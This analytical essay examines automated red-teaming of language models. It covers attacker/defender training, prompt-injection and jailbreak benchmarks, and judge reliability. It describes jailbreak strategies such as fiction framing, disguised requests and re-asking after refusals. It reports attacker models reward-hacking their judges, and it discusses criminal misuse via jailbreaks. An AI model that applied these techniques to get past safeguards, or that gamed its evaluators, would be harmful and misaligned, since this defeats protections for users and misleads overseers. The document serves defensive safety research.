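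Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who reads each reply and adjusts has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. An attack that has worked once will probably work again, so the first success may lead to thousands more.

In a public challenge described in Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 95%. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because this was a different model with explicit rules about email, and most of the senders were presumably amateurs. It does show that a large number of attempts doesn't guarantee a success.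 The volume of email also got a Google account suspended, so mass attempts can attract attention.

Training probably won't stop every attack. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. So however good the training gets, it makes sense to keep other limits, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent makes a payment.

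### Two experiments with small models

The cleanest way to measure an attacker's effect would be to train copies of one model against different attackers and keep everything else the same. This is expensive for a model the size of GPT-5.6, but academic and industry researchers have come close with small open-weights models.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method from researchers at Meta that first appeared in December 2025. AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites a plain request, harmful or harmless, without changing what it asks for, and the defender answers. A judge then picks the better of two answers, because language models are more reliable at comparing two answers than at scoring one. When the researchers used scores instead, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks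 rose from 4.7% to 14.1%.

Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make each kind of request look like the other, and the defender has to learn to tell them apart. The researchers avoid a zero-sum rule, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish.

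The attacker and the defender share no weights. Some earlier work used one model for both roles, but a model that will write attacks when prompted the right way is unsafe to release. OpenAI also avoids this problem by training its product separately.

Microsoft's AdvGRPO followed in June 2026. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between updating the attacker and the defender, ten steps at a time. They first train the attacker alone, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and an untrained attacker falls behind before the defender has learned much. They also mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them helpfully.

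Both teams trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried attackers of two sizes.

| Measure | AdvGame: before | AdvGame: after | AdvGRPO: before | AdvGRPO: after, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO: after, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of standard jailbreaks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Success of disguised harmful requests | 69.6% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
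| Success of jailbreaks people had shared | 36.3% | 10.3% | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, first test | 100% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests answered, second test | 82.4% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The "before" columns describe the same model but disagree, so the two teams must have measured differently. Only the change within each experiment means much. For instance, Bullwinkel and colleagues claim better results than AdvGame on the second test of harmless requests, but their starting figure was 13 points higher.

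Both methods made the model much harder to attack, and its general abilities hardly changed. On a broad knowledge test, the AdvGame defender scored 71.8% before and after training, and the AdvGRPO defenders lost at most 0.2 points.

The experiments disagree somewhat about how good the attacker needs to be. In AdvGRPO the larger attacker produced a clearly tougher defender. Paulus and colleagues ran a version of AdvGame in which the attacker learned only to produce output in the right format and never got better at jailbreaking. Disguised requests then succeeded 16.6% of the time, against 8.5% with a fully trained attacker and 69.6% with no training of the defender at all. The weak attacker therefore delivered most of the benefit:

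(69.6 − 16.6) ÷ (69.6 − 8.5) ≈ 87%

Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important, and doing so did halve the remaining failures. But this result also suggests that a developer with a poorly defended model can get most of the safety benefit without building anything dangerous. A strong attacker is easier to justify for a company like OpenAI, whose models already resist the easy attacks and which cares mainly about the failures that remain.

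### Attacks from strangers

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a model trained to resist one attacker will also resist others. The model may have learned to resist only the attacker it trained against.

AdvGame's results are encouraging up to a point. Training reduced the success rate of Paulus and colleagues' own attacker against Qwen from 55.6% to 11.3% of requests, with ten tries at each. Two other automated attackers that write ordinary language succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%, although Qwen hadn't trained against them. A third method, which produces unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3%. Qwen's training carried over to new attacks in ordinary language, but it was less effective against a kind of attack that wasn't used in training.

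Training protected models less well against human attacks. When Paulus and colleagues trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but that of jailbreaks people had shared fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found limited progress on those jailbreaks. Their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during training, so the defender saw little else, which they think may explain the result. Two techniques for keeping a model's output varied didn't broaden the attacker's approaches, probably because they changed the wording but not the strategy.

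GPT-Red had more defenders and far more computing power, so its attacks may well be more varied. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan tests this fairly because human contestants wrote the injections. In July 2026, Anthropic ran 1,130 of them, chosen because they worked across different models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

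Sol, which OpenAI trained on the finished GPT-Red, was hardly any better than GPT-5.5 at resisting attackers it had not trained against. This is the strongest evidence against the argument. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protections those included, and OpenAI's own later test on a larger set of attacks gave Sol an even higher figure. A better defence of GPT-Red is that GPT-5.5 had already trained on its precursors, so the comparison shows only what training on the finished version added.

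The three versions of GPT-5.6 give another reason for doubt:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, success by attempts | People's injections, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models' ranking by resistance to GPT-Red is the exact reverse of their ranking by resistance to human attackers. Luna resisted GPT-Red best, but people's attacks broke it more than twice as often as they broke Sol. With only three models this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that GPT-Red is a good test of how well models resist people. Luna may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks without learning the general rule as well as Sol, the larger model, did.

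The argument's best support comes from the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after continuing the same kind of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect injections by the company's own attacker succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% for Sol, about an eighteenfold improvement. On 1,810 human-written attacks from Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. The two tests measure success differently, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gain carried over to human attackers.

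Astra had its safeguards switched on for the Gray Swan test, so some of the threefold improvement may come from them rather than from training. Safeguards around a model can greatly reduce successful attacks by themselves. In Anthropic's browser tests, 31.5% of attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, but only 0.08% did when filters were applied to what the model reads and what it tries to do. GPT-Red also hasn't put OpenAI ahead of its rivals. In Anthropic's July run of the Gray Swan test, Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards failed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with Sol's 3.1% on a single attempt.

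Resistance to jailbreaks also improved little in GPT-5.6 and more in Astra. GPT-5.6 did about as well as its predecessors, and so did the revised versions in OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI held some attackers out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused a high share of the attacks across these tests.

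Older models' low scores on those tests prove little, because OpenAI chose prompts written to break those models. A second test is more informative, because its attackers adapted over several messages and differed considerably from the ones in training. Astra again did better than earlier models. These attackers still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so they differed less from the training attackers than Gray Swan's contestants did.

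### Does the model just refuse more?

A model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) call rejecting all requests the naive strategy for robustness and point out that a user's intentions may become clear only over several messages. A model that has to decide whether to help on the first message will either turn away some innocent people or help some attackers.

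Training made the small models refuse more harmless requests on some tests. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 69.9% of the harmless requests in one test, down from 98.8%. On another test its rate rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the measured effect depends heavily on which requests are used. Qwen's rate fell much less. In AdvGRPO, the larger attacker made the defender more resistant to attack but also made it refuse more often, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8% on the first test in the table.

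OpenAI appears to have mostly avoided this problem. Its defenders earned rewards for completing the user's task, so ignoring every email that contained an instruction would have earned them less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities, and it also tested for needless refusals. It concludes that the model resists malicious instructions better and isn't simply refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

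Users of GPT-5.6 may still have noticed more refusals. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless users' work. That interference comes from the layers around the model, not from training against GPT-Red.

Gray Swan's figures can't settle the question because they count only successful attacks. A model that abandoned its task whenever an email looked suspicious would get a perfect score. An outside test could also measure how many users' tasks the model finishes while the attack is present.

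## When the attacker is rewarded for the wrong thing

A developer wants its attacker model to find real and dangerous flaws, but training can only reward the attacker for its score. The score usually comes from a judge, and when the judge is wrong, the attacker can score well without finding anything worth fixing. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes it as "a key challenge" in automated red teaming.

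### High scores without dangerous flaws

The most direct method is to fool the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise the system's score from a judge. The judge gave high marks for certain keywords, so the program made the system open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. This raised the score but added nothing to the explanations.

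Other attacks succeed only on a technicality. In one task that Wallace and colleagues used, the developer had told the target not to output emoji, symbols or pictograms. The attacker, playing the user, asked for a reply in Chinese. Such a reply fails the automatic check, so the attacker wins, though nobody would call this a security flaw. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

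An attack can also draw an answer that looks harmful but is useless or false. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without them as a success, even if it is nonsense. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark that was an early attempt to do better, also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks both ways. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% when a model scored the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions.

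If every kind of harm earns the same reward, an attacker can earn the full reward by eliciting only the easiest kind. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker trained with a typical content filter may learn only to elicit profanity, even if the filter can recognise much worse. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that attackers trained by several earlier methods settled on a single category of harm. An attacker can also repeat one successful attack with small changes, which is easier still and earns the full reward every time.

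### How a small error rate misleads

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, and 1% of them really succeed. The judge catches 95% of the real successes and wrongly passes only 2% of the failures:

Real successes passed: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Failures passed: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Successes reported: 95 + 198 = 293

Share that are real: 95 ÷ 293 ≈ 32%

The judge correctly labels 98% of the failures, but failures outnumber real successes by 99 to 1, so the failures it mislabels as successes outnumber the real ones. The problem gets worse as safeguards improve. If only 0.1% of attempts really succeed, the same judge reports about 209 successes, of which fewer than 5% are real.

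Counting by scenario magnifies the judge's error. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, its mistakes are independent, and a developer calls a scenario broken when any of 100 attempts passes. A perfectly safe scenario then has an 87% chance of looking broken (1 − 0.98^100). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. In its comparison of attacks, a method that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false passes and the lowest afterward.

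Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were right about 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Accuracy on flagged answers also depends on how common harmful answers are in the sample, so the classifier's 83.5% would fall sharply on a run in which only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

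*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at answers produced under attack, which developers rarely include when they validate judges. The researchers collected 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and had people label them. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. That result overstates how bad the judges are in general, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the human standard was also lenient, since an answer counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work.

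Which of two models looks weaker can depend on the judge used to score the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Why training makes it worse

In the base-rate example, 198 of the 293 rewards would go to failed attacks, so about two-thirds of the encouragement would be for fooling the judge. Suppose that training then doubles the real successes, but also raises the share of failures that the judge passes from 2% to 20%:

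| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes in 10,000 attempts | 100 | 200 |
| Real successes that the judge passes | 95 | 190 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 198 | 1,960 |
| Successes reported | 293 | 2,150 |
| Share that are real | 32% | 9% |

The reported success rate has risen more than sevenfold, and most of the rise comes from false passes. The "after" figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect false passes to grow faster than real successes. The 2% came from attempts that nobody had tuned to fool the judge, and fooling a judge is often easier than beating a well-defended target. Developers also fix the target's flaws as they find them, but usually leave the judge unchanged.

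*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect on school maths problems, where the truth is easy to check. Wang trained a small model to satisfy judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a mid-sized judge, the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 36% to 78%. With the strongest, it rose from 22% to 54%. The model's real accuracy stayed at around 60% with both. Rewarding correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points. Many of the wrong solutions were fluent and nearly right. One that the strongest judge passed was correct until the last line, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

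Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. They multiplied how often the model tries a trick before training by how often the judge passes it. For example, a trick that the model tries 20 times in 1,000 and the judge passes 60% of the time earns 12 rewards. A trick that the model tries only five times earns fewer than five, even if the judge passes it 90% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where a model exploited its judge, it started with the trick with the highest product. The trick that the judge passed most often came first in only six. A developer can measure both numbers before training and repair the most exposed weakness, but one repair may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick in four further runs, the model moved on to another.

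The models exploited their judges only on hard problems. Training compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so if the judge wrongly passes one attempt and fails the other seven, training strongly reinforces the one that passed. An attacker facing a well-defended target is in much the same position, because nearly all its attempts fail.

Both experiments used maths problems instead of jailbreaks. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the tricks, because their original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce them. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary training, but probably less so about an attacker model, whose job is to write deceptive text.

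### Collapse of variety

An attacker rewarded only for success earns as much for the hundredth copy of an attack as for the first. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times against a smaller defender that was also learning. He measured variety as the average difference in meaning between eight attacks written for the same goal. By the final check, variety had fallen by 37–39%, and near-copies had risen from at most 4.5% of pairs to 13–21%. Meanwhile, the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

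One broad strategy, asking for the content as fiction or as a hypothetical, accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end. A developer looking only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement. In all three runs, at least one of eight attacks eventually succeeded for every goal.

Part of the measured loss came from attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, the loss is about 30%. The success figures also need some caution because Tava's judge was one of the four that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the attacker may partly have learned which attacks that judge counts as successful.

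In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether attackers lose variety because the defender learns to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few that work. He found that variety fell faster when the defender was frozen. Halfway through training, the attacker had kept 50% of its original variety against the frozen defender, compared with 89% against one that was learning. He attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding only success, because attacks resembling earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often and training kept reinforcing them. He ran each condition only once, but Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies when only the attacker was learning.

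### What the errors cost

False successes waste the time of the people who repair safeguards. In the base-rate example, staff would investigate 293 reports and find that 198 describe flaws that don't exist. The harm is greater if staff train the target on the attacks without investigating them first. A target punished for answering in Chinese may learn to refuse Chinese speakers, which makes the product worse without making anyone safer.

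An attacker that stops varying its strategies gives developers false confidence. Suppose a target is vulnerable to ten strategies and the attacker has settled on one. The developer trains the target against the attacker until that strategy stops working. The attacker's success rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but the other nine strategies would still work. The developer may conclude that the target is safe when the attacker has only stopped exploring. The attacker in Microsoft's AdvGRPO experiment, whose range of attacks narrowed, may be a mild case.

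Developers can check whether an attacker has lost skill by running it against older versions of the target. If it now fails against those too, it has lost skill, and its low success rate is little evidence that the current target is robust. Wallace and colleagues ran this check and found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. This rules out a loss of skill, though an attacker with only a few strong strategies could still pass the test. Developers could also train a new attacker from scratch against the finished target. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the old attacker had missed an easy attack.

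### Making the judge harder to fool

When an attack is supposed to cause a definite event, a rule written in code can check for it, such as whether a secret number appears in an answer or a file reached an outside address. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a good reason to prefer such rules. Its model judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. But rules also have loopholes, as the request for Chinese shows, and code can't determine whether advice about a pathogen is dangerous.

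For jailbreaks, which Wallace and colleagues have to score with a rubric, they add two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask the target to translate or reformat it, because the user learns nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation. These filters close only known loopholes, so someone still has to read the attacks to notice new ones.

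Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an attack counts as a success only when two judges like the one in the base-rate example both say it worked. If their errors are independent, they wrongly count about 4 failures as successes instead of 198, and the share of reported successes that are real rises from 32% to 96%. But the evidence suggests that judges share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Most judges also work in a similar way. Five of the six evaluators compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) rely on language models. Pairing a language model with a rule-based judge or a human one is likely to be a better check than using three language models.

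Experts need to review only a small random sample to estimate how many reported successes are real. If they check 50 of the 293 and find that 16 are real, the developer can estimate that 32% of all the reported successes are real, give or take about 13 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends correcting success rates in this way, and collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Experts should also sample the reported failures, since a judge that misses most real jailbreaks makes a target look safe.

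Human reviewers need written rules too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI (2026), points out that without such rules, reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same conversation. Scale AI's graders rate the request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent request look malicious.

A held-out judge, which the attacker never trains against, shows whether the attacker has learned to attack or only to exploit the judge used in training. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with one kind of judge and tested it with separate detectors, on goals it hadn't seen. It still did better than the untrained model, so it had learned more than the first judge's quirks. The held-out judge has to stay out of training because any judge can be attacked. Gao used a classifier's published weights to attack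 it and reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts that an answer was harmful.

The best test is whether an answer would actually help someone with bad intentions. Oathout and colleagues ask what the user would still have to supply. Working code leaves the user only to find a victim, while an explanation also leaves them to write the code. When the AI under attack is a coding agent, they have experts judge what it built. Expert review is too slow to score every training attempt, but it can be used to check whether the faster judge is rewarding the right things.

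*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) offers a faster method that replaces the judge's single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks. It misses more jailbreaks but gives fewer false passes, which is often a good trade in training. In the base-rate example, a judge that caught 70% of real successes and passed 0.1% of failures would report about 80 successes, 88% of them real. Such a judge would be a poor choice for the final test before release, where a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm. The paper also warns that an attacker might learn to game the method if it were used as the reward.

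### Keeping the attacks varied

In 2024, OpenAI rewarded attackers for differing from their earlier attempts, but attackers can game that reward too. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers could satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. Its method keeps a running record of strategies and rewards the attacker for finding ones the record doesn't cover.

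Other methods change the aim of training. An attacker that maximises its expected reward does best by repeating its best attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, so an attack with half the reward of another still appears half as often. *Active Attacks* changes the target during training, which pushed its attacker from easy goals to harder ones. That attacker covered 6 of 11 categories of harm, up from one.

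GPT-Red's many defenders also helped keep its attacks varied. When Wallace and colleagues tried a single defender, their attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies, whereas defenders with different strengths forced the attacker to look for each one's weakness. Using varied defenders is probably the hardest of these methods to game, because just rewording an attack won't beat a defender that resists the underlying strategy. It is also expensive, since the developer needs many strong models to attack.

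### Don't human testers do the same?

Human bounty hunters are also paid for results, which gives them a reason to overclaim. They can submit variations on one trick, concentrate on the easiest goals and exaggerate the severity of their results. In Anvil's hacking tests, Anthropic disallowed nine of the eleven breaches that outside experts claimed. Human results therefore need checking too, and it is unfair to compare an attacker model's verified successes with people's unverified claims, or the reverse.

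A company can check eleven claims by hand, but training produces far too many for that. In Tava's first three runs, the attacker wrote 110,592 attacks in training, and the judge counted about 28,000 of them as successes. At five minutes each, one expert would need more than 2,300 hours to check those successes, well over a year of full-time work. Training therefore has to rely on automated judges, and some of their errors are unavoidable.

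When an attacker model is rewarded for an attack that didn't work, it becomes more likely to produce that attack on every later attempt, and people may not notice until an expert reads a sample. A bounty hunter who gets paid for a false claim may also try it again, but the company can refuse to pay the next time and explain why.

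## How much does a specialist add to what general models can already do?

Even if all of an attacker model's successes are real, it adds little when something cheaper would have found the same flaws. The same is true of the danger. Someone who steals an attacker model gains little if a model that anyone can download would already do what they want. Both the benefit and the danger therefore depend on uplift, measured against the best alternative:

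Defender's uplift = harm prevented with the attacker model − harm prevented with the best alternative

Misuser's uplift = harm done with the attacker model − harm done with the best alternative

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It looks at how much AI helps misusers in terms of speed, scale and depth.

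A specialist attacker model can help a developer much more than it helps a misuser. A developer has to test its own model, but someone who wants malicious code can use any model that will write it. A developer also wants to find every serious flaw, while a misuser needs only one. Suppose a target has 20 serious flaws, and in the days before release human testers would find 5 of them and an attacker model would find 15. The attacker model lets the developer fix 10 more. It may add almost nothing for a misuser with months to work, who would probably have found one of the 20 by hand.

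But if the safeguards are so good that people find no way past them and the attacker model finds one, someone who wants to misuse the protected system and has a copy of the attacker goes from no access to full access. A leaked or stolen attacker model therefore becomes more dangerous as safeguards improve.

### Does attack skill come with general ability?

One argument that specialists add little risk is that any capable general model is already a good attacker. If so, a leaked specialist would only give attackers earlier access to abilities that the next general model will have anyway.

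The best evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, and the 29 targets included both open-weight models and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers to seek answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try worked, according to a judge that took no part in the attack.

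The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success correlated most strongly with scores in the social sciences, including psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and mathematics. Attacking a model may therefore draw on the same skills as persuading a person, although a correlation can't prove it.

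For a single target, success depends on the gap between the attacker's ability and the target's. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each percentage *p* to a logit, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This turns 50% into 0, 90% into about 2.2 and 99% into about 4.6, so a point gained near the top of the exam counts for more than one in the middle. With their median values across targets, the relationship is:

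logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Plotted as a percentage, the attacker's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises relative to the target's. A much weaker attacker almost always fails and a much stronger one almost always succeeds, so extra ability makes the most difference between those extremes. When attacker and target are equally able, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. To succeed on half the requests against a target that scores 80%, an attacker needs to score about 86%.

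### The forecast for human testers

People don't get much more able from one year to the next, but models do. Panfilov and colleagues therefore forecast that human red-teamers will become less and less effective. They assume that a human tester is equivalent to an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, and the formula then gives:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
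| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The direction of the results is more believable than the exact numbers. An exam score is a strange way to measure how cunning a person is, and a few faulty questions could account for the difference between a target model that scores 95% and one that scores 98%. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that people reuse tricks they discovered on earlier tasks, which the study's four methods don't fully imitate.

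Later results fit the forecast, but they don't show that the targets' greater ability was the cause. According to 智东西's account of Anvil, human testers found it harder to discover serious flaws in limited time as Anthropic strengthened its protections. Those protections include separate classifiers, which can stop an attack even if the model itself is no more capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that testers failed to break one classifier system completely in 1,700 hours, even though it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Human-written injections worked less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra had more safety training as well as more ability.

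Panfilov and colleagues found the same complication in their data. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of Meta's safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A developer can therefore make a model harder to break than its general ability would suggest. However, the early Llama 2 models also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests.

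Persistence can also make up for a lack of superior ability. Anvil runs on Claude and attacks Claude, so the gap in ability is small, yet it broke all 24 of its hacking pairs. The formula's 31% forecast assumes at most 25 tries per request. On the hardest set of hacking tasks, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task, and more than 84% of its sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the limit of what a classifier would allow. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to what a patient human or AI attacker with good tools can do.

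The ability of a model already in use stays fixed while new open-weights models keep improving, so the gap between them moves in the attackers' favour. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

### An able model that will attack

Panfilov and colleagues removed the attacker models' refusals before testing them. That was reasonable for measuring skill, but many misusers would face those refusals.

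Anvil shows how large the obstacle can be. It succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, as the argument from general ability predicts. But when Anthropic left the safeguards on the attacking Claude switched on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Out of 100 sessions at that rate:

Blocked at the first request: 97 × 0.85 ≈ 82

Blocked later: 97 − 82 = 15

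Not blocked: 3

Someone trying to build a copy of Anvil on an ordinary Claude account would have to start about 33 sessions to get one that ran, and the other 32 would give Anthropic good reason to close the account. They would more or less need a jailbreak to build the tool that finds jailbreaks. A capable model that will attack may therefore be the scarce resource, and a company that builds an attacker model creates one.

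How much a specialist adds depends on what open-weights models can do, since anyone can remove their safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

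Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. The next version of GLM, GLM-5.3, soon came close to matching it. Summarising Anthropic's tests, Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

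Many misusers wouldn't need to remove a model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI had a similar experience with GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was slightly more favourable in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describing that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

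These comparisons measure hacking, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. Skill at breaking other models' safeguards may spread faster or slower. But if that skill follows general ability as closely as Panfilov and colleagues found, a stolen attack system built on a general model would probably put a misuser ahead by months rather than years.

General ability may not predict how well a model attacks once it has been trained to do so. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve, which relies on exam scores, could miss such a case, because training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker while hardly changing its score. Tava's small attacker appeared to improve in this way, although the judge he used to score its attacks was unreliable. GPT-Red also beat a version of GPT-5.5 that was only prompted to attack, but the test was too small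 to show by how much. The argument that attack skill comes with general ability is therefore fairly convincing for Anvil and much weaker for GPT-Red.

### What misusers do now

The easiest way around a refusal is to ask another model. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with hacking, covering eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

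That is about 814 requests for the open model and fewer than 19 for each of the best two. The test consisted of single messages, so it is weak evidence of how well the closed models would resist someone who kept trying. It also didn't check whether the malicious code would work. But someone who needs only ordinary malicious code can clearly get a lot of it without defeating a strong safeguard.

Some criminals still prefer closed models, probably because they are better. Trim, whose hacking tool Mascellino describes, used Claude Opus 4.8 to take serious flaws further and the open model GLM-5 to write reports. He first posted a guide to his jailbreaks on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, and by 21 June he was back with a product that used methods he had already written up there. The guide recommended other models for when Claude refused. Trim needed some persistence but very little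 money, since he bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4.

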